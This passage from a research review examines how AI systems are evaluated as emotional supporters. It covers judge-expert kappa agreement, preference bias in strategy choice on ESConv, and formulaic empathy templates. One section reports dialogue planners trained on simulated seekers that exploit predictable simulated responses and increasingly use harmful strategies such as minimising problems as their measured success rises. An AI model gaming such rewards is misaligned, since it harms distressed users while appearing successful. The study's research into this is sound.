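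Comparing 0.60 with 0.58 slightly favors Gemini, though, because the 0.58 is for one expert against another, while Gemini was compared with the median of three experts, which is steadier than any one person's rating. If kappa behaved like a correlation and the experts' errors were independent, a fourth expert of the same quality would reach about 0.68 against the average of the other three. Gemini's 0.60 is close to that, but lower. The experts might also have agreed more with better training. They received only a brief overview of each set of questions, whereas communication researchers normally train their raters together until they agree well enough.

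Most crowd workers also had much less guidance than Gemini, which was given a long guide from the experts' own team and examples of their scoring. But instruction doesn't explain the whole gap. EPITOME's raters had up to an hour of training, and their agreement with the experts on exploring feelings was still only 0.51, compared with Gemini's 0.76.

### The six Lend an Ear dimensions

Kumar and colleagues developed the Lend an Ear questions themselves. Three cover what a supporter should do: validate emotions, encourage the seeker to elaborate, and show understanding by paraphrasing. The other three cover what a supporter should avoid: giving unsolicited advice, shifting the focus to oneself, and dismissing emotions. Raters score each from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much").

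The table shows the median kappa between pairs of experts, followed by the kappa between each of the other raters and the experts' median rating. The last column comes from a later study, discussed below.

| Dimension | Expert pairs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Crowd | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Encouraging elaboration | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
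| Demonstrating understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Self-oriented | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

Gemini was best at judging whether a supporter encouraged elaboration and worst at judging whether they dismissed the seeker's emotions. Encouragement to elaborate is easy to see because it usually takes the form of a question. Dismissal is often polite, and recognising it requires working out how the remark affects the particular seeker. In one conversation the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive because it treated the seeker's trouble as something everyone has. One crowd worker agreed, but others thought it validated the seeker's emotions, encouraged elaboration or demonstrated understanding.

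The experts agreed moderately well about dismissal, so the question is not too vague to answer. The researchers tried two styles of prompt on all three models, and no kappa for dismissal exceeded 0.14. If few conversations were dismissive, a handful of disagreements would lower kappa, as in the second example above. Still, an average kappa of 0.60 is weak evidence that a judge will notice a supporter brushing someone off, which is one of the main things a developer would want it to notice.

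### From whole conversations to single turns

The experts rated whole conversations, but researchers who want to improve a model need to know which replies were good. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) therefore adapted the framework to single turns. The judge, an open model called gpt-oss-120b, read the conversation up to a given supporter turn and scored that turn on one dimension at a time. Its prompt included the guide and three expert-scored examples.

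The researchers tested the judge on the 315 supporter turns in the 50 Lend an Ear conversations. No expert had rated single turns, so they averaged the judge's turn scores into one score per conversation. The judge's average kappa with the experts' median was 0.58, while the three pairs of experts averaged 0.52, 0.55 and 0.58. Errors on individual turns can cancel out in an average, so this result supports using the judge to compare whole conversations or systems, but it doesn't establish that the judge can identify which turn went wrong.

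The six scores combine into one by reversing the undesirable ones:

Overall score = [validation + elaboration + understanding + (6 − advice) + (6 − self-focus) + (6 − dismissal)] / 6

A turn that did none of the six things would score 1 on every dimension and 3.00 overall. The people in Lend an Ear averaged 2.90, slightly below what a supporter who neither helped nor offended would score. They were ordinary participants in an online study, so they may have been poor supporters. But the questions were written for whole conversations, in which a supporter has time to validate, ask and paraphrase. When the questions are applied to a single turn, a reply scores higher if it does all three at once.

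### Tests by other researchers

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) largely confirms the main result with newer models. Two raters from a university counselling programme and two model judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored 60 GPT-5.6 replies to Reddit posts. They rated how far each reply soothed the seeker, offered another way of seeing the situation, and endorsed the seeker's account of causes and blame. The model judges' kappas with the average of the two human raters ranged from 0.63 to 0.72. The human raters' kappas with each other were 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsement.

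The judges fell short of the human raters' level of agreement on soothing but exceeded it on endorsement. Chi and colleagues warn against reading the endorsement result as superhuman skill, because an average rating is easier to match than one person's. They also chose replies to cover a wide range of endorsement, which tends to raise kappa.

Untrained raters did badly in this study as well, noticing by majority vote only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters had marked. A language model whose ratings match those of untrained raters may therefore have learned to overlook the same things.

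*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results. Four model judges and three experts with psychiatric training rated replies to 1,000 people's messages, each of which had one human reply and nine from models. The researchers averaged the ratings for each source of replies and measured agreement between the judges and the experts with the intraclass correlation, which, like kappa, is 1 when agreement is perfect. For empathy, the correlation was between 0.84 and 0.91 for the order of the sources but between 0.29 and 0.50 for the scores themselves, because every model judge rated empathy 0.58 to 0.82 points higher than the experts did on a five-point scale.

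These results are compatible with those of Kumar and colleagues. A judge can be good at ranking two supporters by empathy while overrating both, so its rankings are more trustworthy than absolute scores such as 4.7 out of 5. Even the rankings are uncertain because so few sources were compared. The 95% confidence interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most consistent judge of empathy, ran from 0.43 to 0.96.

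The judges' consistency on safety was only 0.26 to 0.69. Badawi and colleagues suggest that the models lack the necessary expertise, but the experts' safety ratings averaged about 4.7 out of 5, so there was little difference between the sources for a judge to detect. The study can't separate these two explanations. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found a similar contrast, in which GPT-4o's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.65 for empathy and 0.34 for ethical guidance.

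The clearest counterexample is *EmplifAI* (2026), which concerns Japanese conversations about medical problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether replies by one of OpenAI's models were polite, accurate and suitable as advice, and found nothing wrong with them. Human raters, who wanted emotional validation, disagreed. Kumar and colleagues' prompt told the judge at length to put validation before solutions, which may be why Gemini did better in their study. If so, a judge's reliability depends on both the model and its instructions, and a study that writes its own prompt can't assume that the 0.60 applies to its judge.

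### What a high kappa leaves open

The supporters in Kumar and colleagues' study were all people, many of them writing quickly and without much skill. Researchers mostly use model judges to score other models, whose replies are longer, more fluent and almost always kind. A judge that can tell a clumsy human reply from a good one may not be able to tell a reply suited to the person from a generic one when both are fluent.

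There is some reason to doubt that a language model can judge empathy. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) argue in *EMPA* that a judge asked for a single verdict can give too much credit to fluency, and that a single empathy score rewards strong emotional language even when it doesn't suit the person. Human raters may have the same preferences, in which case a model's agreement with them would hide the problem. *HEART* attributes the models' agreement with people partly to stylistic warmth and fluency. In Chi and colleagues' study, the two model judges agreed more closely with each other (0.75 to 0.78) than with the trained raters. The models may share blind spots, or they may just apply a rubric more consistently than people do.

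Zhang and colleagues recommend having the judge check specific criteria, cite evidence for each, and use a fixed rule to turn the checks into a score. This should make the scores depend less on how impressive a reply sounds, but the criteria themselves may still be wrong. In Lend an Ear, "I have been in that position as well" counts against a supporter, whereas ESConv includes self-disclosure among its support strategies. Lend an Ear also has no penalty for too much validation. In Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026), Matthew Groh, one of the study's authors, gives the example of telling someone "You did everything right, this had nothing to do with you" to avoid a hard truth. A judge could apply the six questions correctly and still reward that reply.

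The Perceived Empathy collection includes seekers' own ratings of how understood, validated and cared for a reply made them feel. Median kappa with the seekers was 0.11 for the experts and 0.33 for the crowd workers. Kumar and colleagues suggest that seekers and crowd workers both inflated their scores out of politeness, which would make their ratings look similar. Most seekers did choose 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, and kappa falls when one group consistently scores higher than another, even if both rank the replies in the same order. The experts' low kappa therefore doesn't prove that they misjudged the replies, but it leaves little basis for assuming that a model that matches experts can also predict how a reply felt to the person who received it.

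Feeling understood is also only part of being helped. In the invented conversation about the lost job, a model and three professors might all give the supporter the highest score for understanding Marta's shame. But the transcript ends before she talks to her husband, so none of them could know whether the conversation made it easier for her to talk to him.

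## Choosing a support strategy in the ESConv conversations

ESConv's supporters labelled every message with a strategy, so researchers can cut a conversation off, have a model choose the next strategy, and compare its choice with the supporter's. In *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?*, the best-known test of this kind, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that models choose a few strategies far more often than the human supporters did. They named this tendency *preference bias*.

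### How the test works

The released version of ESConv has 1,300 conversations, somewhat more than the original paper describes. Kang and colleagues cut them off after 5 to 15 turns and sorted the 1,889 resulting cases into exploration, comforting and action, based on the strategies the human supporter used around the cut. The prompt gave a model the definitions of the eight strategies, what the seeker had said about the problem before the chat, and the conversation so far. The model had to name a strategy and write a reply that used it. Open models also got two examples, because without them they often broke the format or invented strategies.

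All eight models date from 2023. The strongest was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and the others included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Their scores don't represent current models, but later studies have reused the method and its two measures.

### Proficiency and preference bias

*Proficiency* measures how well the model's choices of strategy match the human supporter's. A strategy's F1 score is twice the number of times the model and the supporter both chose it, divided by the sum of the number of times the model chose it and the number of times the supporter did. Proficiency is the average F1 score across all strategies, so a rare strategy counts as much as a common one.

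Suppose there are only three strategies and 30 test cases, ten for each.

| Human supporter chose | Model chose Question | Model chose Reassurance | Model chose Suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Reassurance | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Suggestion | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The model chose Question six times and was right four times, so the F1 for Question is 8/(6 + 10), or 0.50. The F1 scores for the other two strategies are 0.56 and 0.53. Proficiency is 52.9 on the 100-point scale these studies use.

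To measure preference, Kang and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which *HEART* used to rate writers. Here the competitors are strategies. Each time the model chooses strategy i where the human chose j, i scores a win over j. If wᵢⱼ is the number of such wins, every preference pᵢ starts at 1 and the calculation repeats this update:

pᵢ ← Σⱼ [wᵢⱼ pⱼ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)] ÷ Σⱼ [wⱼᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)]

After 20 rounds, the researchers rescale the preferences so that they average 1. In the example, Reassurance beats Question by 4 to 1 and Suggestion by 4 to 2, and Suggestion beats Question by 2 to 1. Preferences in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1 fit these results exactly, which gives 1.71 for Reassurance, 0.86 for Suggestion and 0.43 for Question. Preference bias is their standard deviation:

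B = √[Σᵢ (pᵢ − 1)² / N] = √[(0.71² + 0.14² + 0.57²) / 3] = 0.53

A model with no preferences scores 0. With eight strategies the maximum is √7, or 2.65, when one strategy takes all the preference.

Once the preferences have settled, correct choices cancel out of the update, so the bias B depends only on the model's mistakes. If the model in the example got another ten cases of each strategy right, its proficiency would rise to 76.8, but its bias would still be 0.53. An accurate model can therefore have a high bias if most of its few mistakes favor the same strategies.

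### Reassurance in place of questions

The table shows how often people and three of the models chose each strategy in a preliminary test with 4,833 cases.

| Strategy | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 16.6% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 19.6% |
| Restatement or Paraphrasing | 7.4% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 8.0% |
| Reflection of Feelings | 12.0% | 10.2% | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| Self-disclosure | 12.9% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 7.3% |
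| Affirmation and Reassurance | 17.9% | 60.0% | 64.0% | 32.0% |
| Providing Suggestions | 16.1% | 20.7% | 7.6% | 11.2% |
| Information | 11.9% | 2.8% | 6.6% | 6.2% |
| Others | 5.2% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| *Preference bias (B)* | – | 1.35 | 1.38 | 0.47 |

GPT-4 reassured the seeker in three out of five cases and almost never asked a question. The kind but premature reply to Marta is an example of this pattern. The pattern hurt GPT-4's score most in exploration, where its F1 (weighted by how common each strategy is) was 11.2, compared with 20.4 in comforting and 21.0 in action. Llama 2 70B asked questions slightly more often than people did and scored highest in exploration.

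GPT-4 matched the human supporter's choice of strategy 22.1% of the time. Kang and colleagues call the models' performance similar to random selection, which would match 12.6%. That understates GPT-4's performance, but only slightly, because a program that always chose "Affirmation and Reassurance" would have matched 17.9%.

They also argue that a model's strong preference for some strategies makes it weak at the ones it rarely uses. As evidence, they report correlations of 0.60 to 0.94 between each model's preference for a strategy and its F1 score on that strategy. Some of this correlation follows from how F1 is calculated, because a model that hardly ever picks a strategy can't score well on it.

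### Which remedies helped

Kang and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias. Three of their methods used only the model itself. In Direct-Refine it revised its first reply, in Self-Refine it wrote feedback on the reply before revising it, and in the third method it described the seeker's state before choosing a strategy. The other methods added external help, either by supplying inferences from COMET (a model of everyday common sense) about what the seeker probably felt or wanted, by putting four example conversations in the prompt, or by using a *strategy planner*, a small Llama 2 model fine-tuned on other ESConv conversations that picked the strategy for the main model to carry out.

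The results below are for GPT-3.5. For the last two columns, crowd workers compared each method's replies with those of plain GPT-3.5. Comparisons not counted in either column were ties.

| Method | Proficiency | Bias | Preferred the method | Preferred plain GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 13.5 | 1.38 | – | – |
| Direct-Refine | 13.4 | 1.60 | – | – |
| Self-Refine | 12.4 | 1.53 | 50.5% | 24.5% |
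| Describing the seeker's state | 9.6 | 1.56 | – | – |
| Common-sense inferences | 12.8 | 0.95 | 52.1% | 20.5% |
| Four examples | 16.9 | 0.82 | 57.2% | 18.2% |
| Strategy planner | 21.1 | 0.36 | 61.1% | 25.0% |

Self-correction lowered proficiency and raised bias, and repeating it made GPT-3.5 use the strategies it already favoured even more. Examples helped up to a point, but with sixteen, bias rose back to 1.14 because GPT-3.5 had begun to overuse the "Others" strategy. The planner did best on both proficiency and bias.

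Kang and colleagues compare this to the contact hypothesis in social psychology, the idea that contact between groups reduces prejudice. A simpler explanation is that the examples and the planner carry information about what ESConv's supporters tend to do, and the test measures how closely models match that behavior.

The human ratings don't closely match the bias scores. Across 100 conversations, three raters compared each pair of replies on whether the seeker would accept the reply, whether it would help, and whether it took the seeker's state into account. They preferred Self-Refine to the plain model by two to one, although Self-Refine scored worse on both proficiency and bias. They also preferred the model prompted with four examples to the plain model by 39 points, compared with 36 for the planner, although the four-example prompt had more than twice the planner's bias.

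The share of poor replies is better evidence that strategy matters. When raters scored replies from 1 to 5, 16.7% of plain GPT-3.5's replies scored below 3. That share fell to 8.0% with the planner and to 3.8% when the prompt supplied the strategy the human had used. Self-Refine made no real difference, at 17.4%.

### Whether models lack the knowledge

In *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspect that a model's bias toward certain strategies arises because it falls back on familiar ones, with unwarranted confidence, when it does not know the right one.

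To find those situations, they had a model answer each conversation ten times, with a different example in the prompt each time. They called a case *highly known* if all ten answers used the human supporter's strategy, *weakly known* if only some did, and *unknown* if none did. They then fine-tuned the model and trained it further with a reward that depended on the category. The reward mainly combined the share of the ten answers that were correct with a term based on the entropy e of the ten strategies, which is 0 when all ten are the same and rises as they spread out. With eight possible strategies, this term was 1 − e/log 8 for highly and weakly known cases, which rewarded consistency, and e/log 8 for unknown cases, which rewarded variety.

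Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's proficiency on ESConv from 21.8 to 24.3 and lowered its bias from 1.30 to 1.03. Fine-tuning on only the weakly known cases also lowered the bias, to 1.11, but proficiency fell to 18.1.

These results show that sorting the training cases is useful. They are much weaker evidence of what causes the bias, since an intervention can reduce a problem without acting on its cause. The category "unknown" is also ambiguous, because it contains every case in which the model never chose what the human chose in ten tries, even if the model's choices were equally good.

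Zhou and colleagues disagree with Kang and colleagues about self-correction. In their tests, Self-Refine cut Llama 3.1 8B's bias from 2.34 to 1.36. But 2.34 is close to the maximum of 2.65, so the bias could not have risen much.

### Strategy scores in 2026

Newer general models still don't choose strategies the way ESConv's supporters did. In *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations*, Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026) note that 17.7% of the 15,325 supporter turns in ESConv contain two or more strategies. A supporter might mention a similar experience, reassure the seeker and then ask a question. Zhu and colleagues let models use several strategies in a turn too, and checked whether they produced the same strategies as the human supporter, in the same order.

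Qwen3-235B matched the full sequence in 15.2% of turns, DeepSeek-R1 in 12.9% and GPT-5 in 0.7%. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B matched it in 25.2% when limited to one strategy per turn, and the best version with several strategies matched it in 33.5%.

GPT-5's score is very low, but exact match is a strict measure. A model scores zero if it reflects a feeling before asking a question when the human only asked the same question. Zhu and colleagues also report a similarity score, which would give such a reply half marks. GPT-5 scored 12.3 out of 100 on this measure, and Qwen3 scored 19.8. The gap between GPT-5's two scores suggests that it usually used more strategies in a turn than the human did. Its replies also differed in length from the human ones by more than twice as much as the other two models' did.

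The evidence from other datasets is thinner. *EmoTrace* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports strategy accuracy of 9.7% for GPT-4 and 64.3% for the paper's own trained system on conversations with video and sound. GPT-4 was more than three years old by then, so the comparison is weak evidence about prompting today. *RESCUE-BENCH* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten more recent models on 191 excerpts from filmed couple and family therapy. The models did fairly well at recognising emotions but struggled to predict the therapist's strategy. This suggests that the difficulty isn't limited to predicting crowd workers' choices, although a therapist with a quarrelling couple has a harder decision than a supporter with one seeker.

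### No dialogue resolved in ten turns

Zhu and colleagues also had each system hold whole conversations based on the 130 situations in ESConv's test set. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, given only instructions, resolved none of them within ten turns. The fine-tuned 8B models resolved between 18 and 52.

GPT-5 played the seeker and also acted as the critic that judged whether the seeker's issue was resolved. As the seeker, it was told to reply in one short sentence. After each turn, the critic assessed the conversation ten times, each time choosing one of four verdicts: the seeker feels worse, feels the same, feels better, or has had the issue solved. The researchers converted the ten verdicts to numbers and averaged them. A conversation succeeded if the average passed a preset threshold and failed if this didn't happen within ten turns.

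Under this standard, a conversation can count as a failure even if the seeker feels better. In one such failure, the seeker is anxious about two old friends who have fallen out, and DeepSeek-R1 helps draft a message that sets boundaries. The seeker reports feeling calmer, and later that the friends have agreed to talk, but the critic's score stays at 0.5 from the fourth exchange on. A success rate of zero therefore doesn't rule out that the model helped all 130 seekers.

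It remains odd that much smaller models passed. They may have learned from ESConv how to end a conversation, whereas the general models kept offering help and the simulated seeker kept accepting it. The human rankings can't settle this, because the three annotators saw only conversations from fine-tuned systems. They also preferred the system that resolved 45 conversations to the one that resolved 52, so the critic's count is an uncertain measure of quality even among fine-tuned systems.

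The study's evidence for its main proposal is weaker than its conclusion implies. Allowing several strategies per turn raised the number of resolved conversations from 18 to 21 or 23, depending on the method. Most of the remaining gain came after Zhu and colleagues added written reasoning and reinforcement learning, which they did not add to the single-strategy system.

### Planners that learn from simulated seekers

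Researchers often use success with a simulated seeker for training as well as for reporting results. A *dialogue planner* chooses the strategy that a language model then carries out. The planner in Kang and colleagues' study learned from human choices, but many others are trained on conversations in which language models play every part. *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined four planners of this kind in emotional support, price negotiation and charity fundraising.

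GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt had a preference bias of 1.38, the same as Kang and colleagues found for GPT-3.5. Two planners trained by reinforcement learning raised it to 1.61 and 1.80. Two planners that search ahead through possible continuations lowered it to 1.20 and 1.32. Each planner shifted the bias in the same direction with Llama 3 70B and Qwen 32B.

To find the source, Huang and colleagues had these three models take turns as supporter, seeker and critic, in all 27 combinations for each planner. They then compared the resulting mixes of strategies on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). In emotional support, similarity fell to between 0.1 and 0.3 when they changed the seeker model. It typically stayed at 0.5 to 0.7 when they changed the supporter, and at about 0.8 when they changed the critic.

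If a simulated seeker tends to brighten up when reassured, the critic records progress and the planner is rewarded, which makes the planner choose reassurance more often. The planner would then have learned how one language model responds when playing a distressed person, and real people may respond differently.

The experiment shows that the choice of simulated seeker strongly affects which strategies a planner favours. It is less direct evidence about total bias, because the plain prompt already produced a bias of 1.38 without a planner, and simulated seekers can account only for what planners add to that.

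Bias rose in all 36 comparisons when the seekers had varied personalities, though Huang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. They suggest that a seeker with a clearly defined personality responds more predictably and is therefore easier to exploit.

In a further test, they added four harmful strategies to the supporter's options, including minimising the seeker's problem and telling the seeker what to do. Over ten rounds of training, planners used the harmful strategies more and more, and their measured success went up. Nothing in the reward discouraged these strategies, but a deployed system might not drift toward them by itself, because the researchers had to word the prompts so that the models would go along with them.

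### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model one correct answer per turn. *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2025) argues that this teaches the model which strategy to use but not why another would be worse. Its method starts from 100 conversations. GPT-4o mini plays both seeker and supporter to explore how each conversation might continue if the supporter used different strategies at each turn. Another model scores these continuations for empathy, information, naturalness and choice of strategy. This produces pairs of replies to the same conversation, one better and one worse.

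They train on the pairs with direct preference optimization, which minimises

−log σ(β log[π(better)/π₀(better)] − β log[π(worse)/π₀(worse)])

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a reply, π₀ is the probability before this training, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls as the better reply gains probability relative to the worse one.

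Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *DecoupledESC*, use the same formula but train two separate models, one to choose the strategy and one to write the reply. They do this because the worse reply in a pair can have the right strategy but clumsy wording, and training on the whole reply then pushes the model away from both.

Each cell below gives proficiency, then bias. "Region-based rewards" is the method of Zhou and colleagues.

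| Method, model and dataset | Plain prompt | Self-Refine | Ordinary fine-tuning | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region-based rewards, Llama 3.1 8B, ESConv | 7.6 / 2.34 | 10.9 / 1.36 | 21.8 / 1.30 | 24.3 / 1.03 |
| Region-based rewards, Qwen2.5 7B, ESConv | 8.1 / 2.22 | 13.4 / 1.16 | 22.1 / 1.79 | 26.2 / 1.12 |
| Decoupled training, Llama 3.1 8B, ESConv | 14.1 / 1.03 | 12.0 / 1.68 | 20.0 / 0.26 | 22.9 / 0.15 |
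| Decoupled training, Qwen2.5 7B, ESConv | 8.1 / 2.17 | 9.6 / 1.45 | 20.3 / 0.31 | 21.8 / 0.22 |
| Chain of Strategy Optimization, Llama 3.1 8B, ExTES | 29.8 / 1.18 | 17.9 / 1.35 | 31.3 / 2.65 | 34.5 / 1.11 |
| Chain of Strategy Optimization, Qwen2.5 7B, ExTES | 19.8 / 2.47 | 11.8 / 1.75 | 21.5 / 2.45 | 23.2 / 2.09 |

On ESConv, fine-tuning matches the human choice of strategy better than prompting does, with scores of 20 to 26 against 8 to 14. Its effect on bias is inconsistent. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered bias to 0.26 in one study and raised it to the maximum of 2.65 in another. The same Llama model with a plain prompt scored 2.34 for bias in one ESConv study and 1.03 in the other. The two studies used different prompts and test cases, and those differences alone changed the bias by more than most of the remedies did.

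The ExTES rows aren't comparable with the rest. ChatGPT generated that dataset, so a high score there means agreeing with ChatGPT.

People prefer the replies of the specially trained models to those of ordinarily trained ones. For overall satisfaction, raters chose Chain of Strategy Optimization over ordinary fine-tuning by 62% to 19%. There are fewer comparisons with a prompted model, and their results are more mixed. In *DecoupledESC*, a model judge rated the fine-tuned Llama higher than the prompted one for empathy (2.64 to 2.36 out of 5) and helpfulness (2.17 to 1.76), but lower for fluency and professionalism. Zhang and colleagues almost eliminated the bias, but a language model classified only 27% of the replies as free of errors such as stock phrases or a lack of empathy.

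### When several strategies would do

All the ESConv scores treat one briefly trained crowd worker's choice as the right answer.

In the invented example, the supporter paraphrases when Marta admits that her husband thinks she is at work. A Reflection of Feelings ("It must be lonely to keep that up all day") or a Question about what stops her from telling him would have worked just as well. If paraphrasing is the recorded choice, a model that picks either of the others gets no credit, the same score it would get for telling her to update her CV.

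Kang and colleagues' data suggest that more than one strategy is often suitable. They had GPT-3.5 write replies using either the human supporter's strategy or one drawn at random, and raters gave these replies averages of 4.06 and 3.92 out of 5, respectively. For Llama 2 70B, the averages were 4.02 and 3.87. If the human's strategy were usually the only suitable one, random choices should have lowered the ratings by far more than 0.15 points. The fall in poor replies from 16.7% to 3.8% suggests that the choice of strategy matters more, but the researchers did not include random strategies in that comparison, so it can't show that the human's particular choice was responsible.

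The scores have also changed little as methods have improved. Kang and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama 2 7B had a proficiency of 21.5, and later, more elaborate methods reach 22 to 26 on the same dataset. We would expect this plateau if supporters' choices were partly arbitrary. Measuring how often several trained people agree about the same turns would test this, as with ratings of empathy. *HEART*'s raters also ranked the ESConv supporters' replies below those of every model, which is a reason to doubt that models should imitate those supporters.

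Low accuracy is therefore poor evidence of bad support. The lopsided mix of strategies is stronger evidence, because arbitrary choices should even out over thousands of cases. A supporter who asks a question in only 1.4% of turns probably couldn't find out what is wrong, even if supporters differ about which turns call for one. Some of the replies that GPT-4 labelled as reassurance may also have ended with a question, which a single label would not record. But psychologists who read the replies in Kang and colleagues' study, without counting labels, also thought that GPT-3.5 affirmed too much.

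## The same moves in every reply and every turn

ESConv scores rest on the assumption that the human supporter chose the right strategy. Two studies from 2026 avoid this assumption by describing what a reply does for the seeker, without marking it right or wrong. One covers single replies and the other conversations, and both found that models repeat themselves more than people do. All six of the conversation study's authors also worked on the other study, so the two aren't independent.

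### Ten empathy tactics

Gueorguieva and colleagues divide a reply into *empathy tactics*, the separate things its phrases do for the seeker. They started with a list from psychological research on empathy and social support, then revised it to ten tactics while reading replies. The table gives their abbreviations for the seven that matter for the template below. The examples are possible remarks to Marta, who has lost her job and hasn't told her husband.

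| Tactic | Letter | What the phrase does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | Gives the supporter's own reaction | "I'm so sorry" |
| Validation | V | Treats the feeling as normal or justified | "Anyone would be shaken" |
| Paraphrasing | P | Says back the seeker's situation or feelings | "You've told nobody since Friday" |
| Empowerment | E | Praises the seeker's strengths | "You've got this" |
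| Reappraisal | R | Offers another way to see the situation | "This is no verdict on your work" |
| Advice | A | Suggests something to do | "Tell him tonight" |
| Information | I | Gives a fact or a resource | "Most people find work within months" |
| Questioning | – | Asks about the situation or feelings | "What scares you most?" |
| Self-disclosure | – | Mentions the supporter's own experience | "I was laid off once too" |
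| Assistance | – | Offers the supporter's own help | "I can help you word it" |

Raters in this study labelled phrases, whereas ESConv's supporters labelled whole messages, so one sentence can contain two tactics. "It's understandable that you're overwhelmed" starts as validation and ends as paraphrasing. Each reply becomes a string of letters that records the order and frequency of its tactics. Raters counted immediate repeats once, so five suggestions in a row are a single A. Three raters labelled 100 replies and agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement), and one of them labelled the rest.

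The comparison covers 3,265 replies from six models and 1,290 from people. Study 1 used the replies to 101 Reddit posts described earlier, with 303 from GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 and 290 from the 27 writers with a psychology background. Study 2 used 1,000 other Reddit posts and newer models from the same families (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3). Its human replies were the most upvoted comment of at least 100 words under each post. There was too much text to label by hand, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Study 1, its labels matched the human ones with an average F1 of 0.70, but only 0.59 for validation and 0.45 for reappraisal.

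Unlike people, each model in Study 1 used nearly the same five tactics for everybody. Paraphrasing appeared in at least 97% of each model's replies, validation in at least 90% and advice in at least 89%. Model replies contained about as many different tactics as human ones, a little over five on average. The same tactics also tended to be common in both, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 between how often each tactic appeared in the models' replies and in human ones.

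### The template, symbol by symbol

The tactics also came in a regular order. Gueorguieva and colleagues describe it with a *regular expression*, a notation that programmers use to search text for patterns. Square brackets mean any one of the letters inside them. A plus sign means one or more times, and a question mark means once or not at all. The opening of the template, which has to match from the start of the reply, is

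`X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`

The table applies it to the start of a GPT-4 Turbo reply. The seeker had written about rages over a video game that had led to self-harm.

| Part | What it allows | What the reply contains |
|---|---|---|
| `X?` | One emotional expression, or nothing | "I'm really sorry to hear that" (X) |
| `[PV]+` | Any run of paraphrasing and validation | A mention of the rage (P), "It's understandable" (V), a mention of the seeker's passion for the game (P) |
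| `[XE]?` | One emotional expression or word of empowerment, or nothing | "it's concerning that" (X) |
| `[AIP]+` | Any run of advice, information and paraphrasing | A mention of the self-harm (P) |

The kind but premature reply to Marta in the invented example also fits the pattern. "I'm so sorry" is X, the lines about her pain and her valid feelings are V, the advice to lean on her family and update her CV is A, and "You've got this!" is E. The resulting string is XVAE, and the opening pattern covers the first three of its four letters, or 75%.

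In Study 1, the opening pattern matched 88% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies, 91% of Qwen2.5's and 92% of Llama 3.1's, compared with 61% of the human replies. It covered 47–60% of the tactics in the replies it matched. To describe the rest, the researchers added runs of validation, emotional expression, empowerment and reappraisal (`[VXER]+`), alternating with further runs of `[AIP]+`. The longest version matched 83–90% of the model replies, covering 85–92% of their content, and matched 40% of the human replies.

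These patterns are looser than the word "template" suggests. A reply can match the opening by validating and then paraphrasing, without giving any advice. The longest version allows seven of the ten tactics in many different orders, so much of what it detects is the absence of the other three: questions, self-disclosure and offers of help.

Study 2 is the fairer test because the researchers developed the patterns on the replies in Study 1, guided by what they noticed in the models' writing. In Study 2, the opening matched 72% of GPT-4o's replies, 88% of Llama 3.3's and 62% of Qwen3's, but only 12% of the Reddit comments. The gap between models and people was wider than in Study 1, mostly because the human replies there came from trained writers doing a paid task, who resemble models much more than Reddit users do. A few of those trained writers may have used a model; the researchers discarded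 the obvious cases but couldn't rule out others. In 68% of the Reddit comments, the writer mentioned an experience of their own. The template doesn't include this, so a comment that begins "I went through this last year" can't match it. None of the models in Study 1 disclosed anything about themselves, which is hard to count against them because they have no past to disclose.

The comparison with human replies may not be fair. Each model answered every post under one prompt, which told it to be a peer supporter and write 100 to 150 words, while the human replies came from many writers, each of whom might be as predictable as a model. Checking whether each of the 27 writers in Study 1 had their own template would settle this. But even if they all did, someone who took a problem to three friends would still get three kinds of reply, whereas models from three companies would probably all give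 the same kind.

### Few questions, and a pattern readers like

Questions were rare in the models' replies in Study 1, appearing in 10.9% of Llama 3.1's, 5.9% of GPT-4 Turbo's and 0.9% of Qwen2.5's. GPT-4 also almost never chose to ask one in the ESConv test. Some of this is due to the task, since a writer who can reply only once to a Reddit post may see little point in asking a question nobody will answer. In the conversations described below, models asked questions more often, in 25–34% of their turns, but still less often than people, who did so in 42%.

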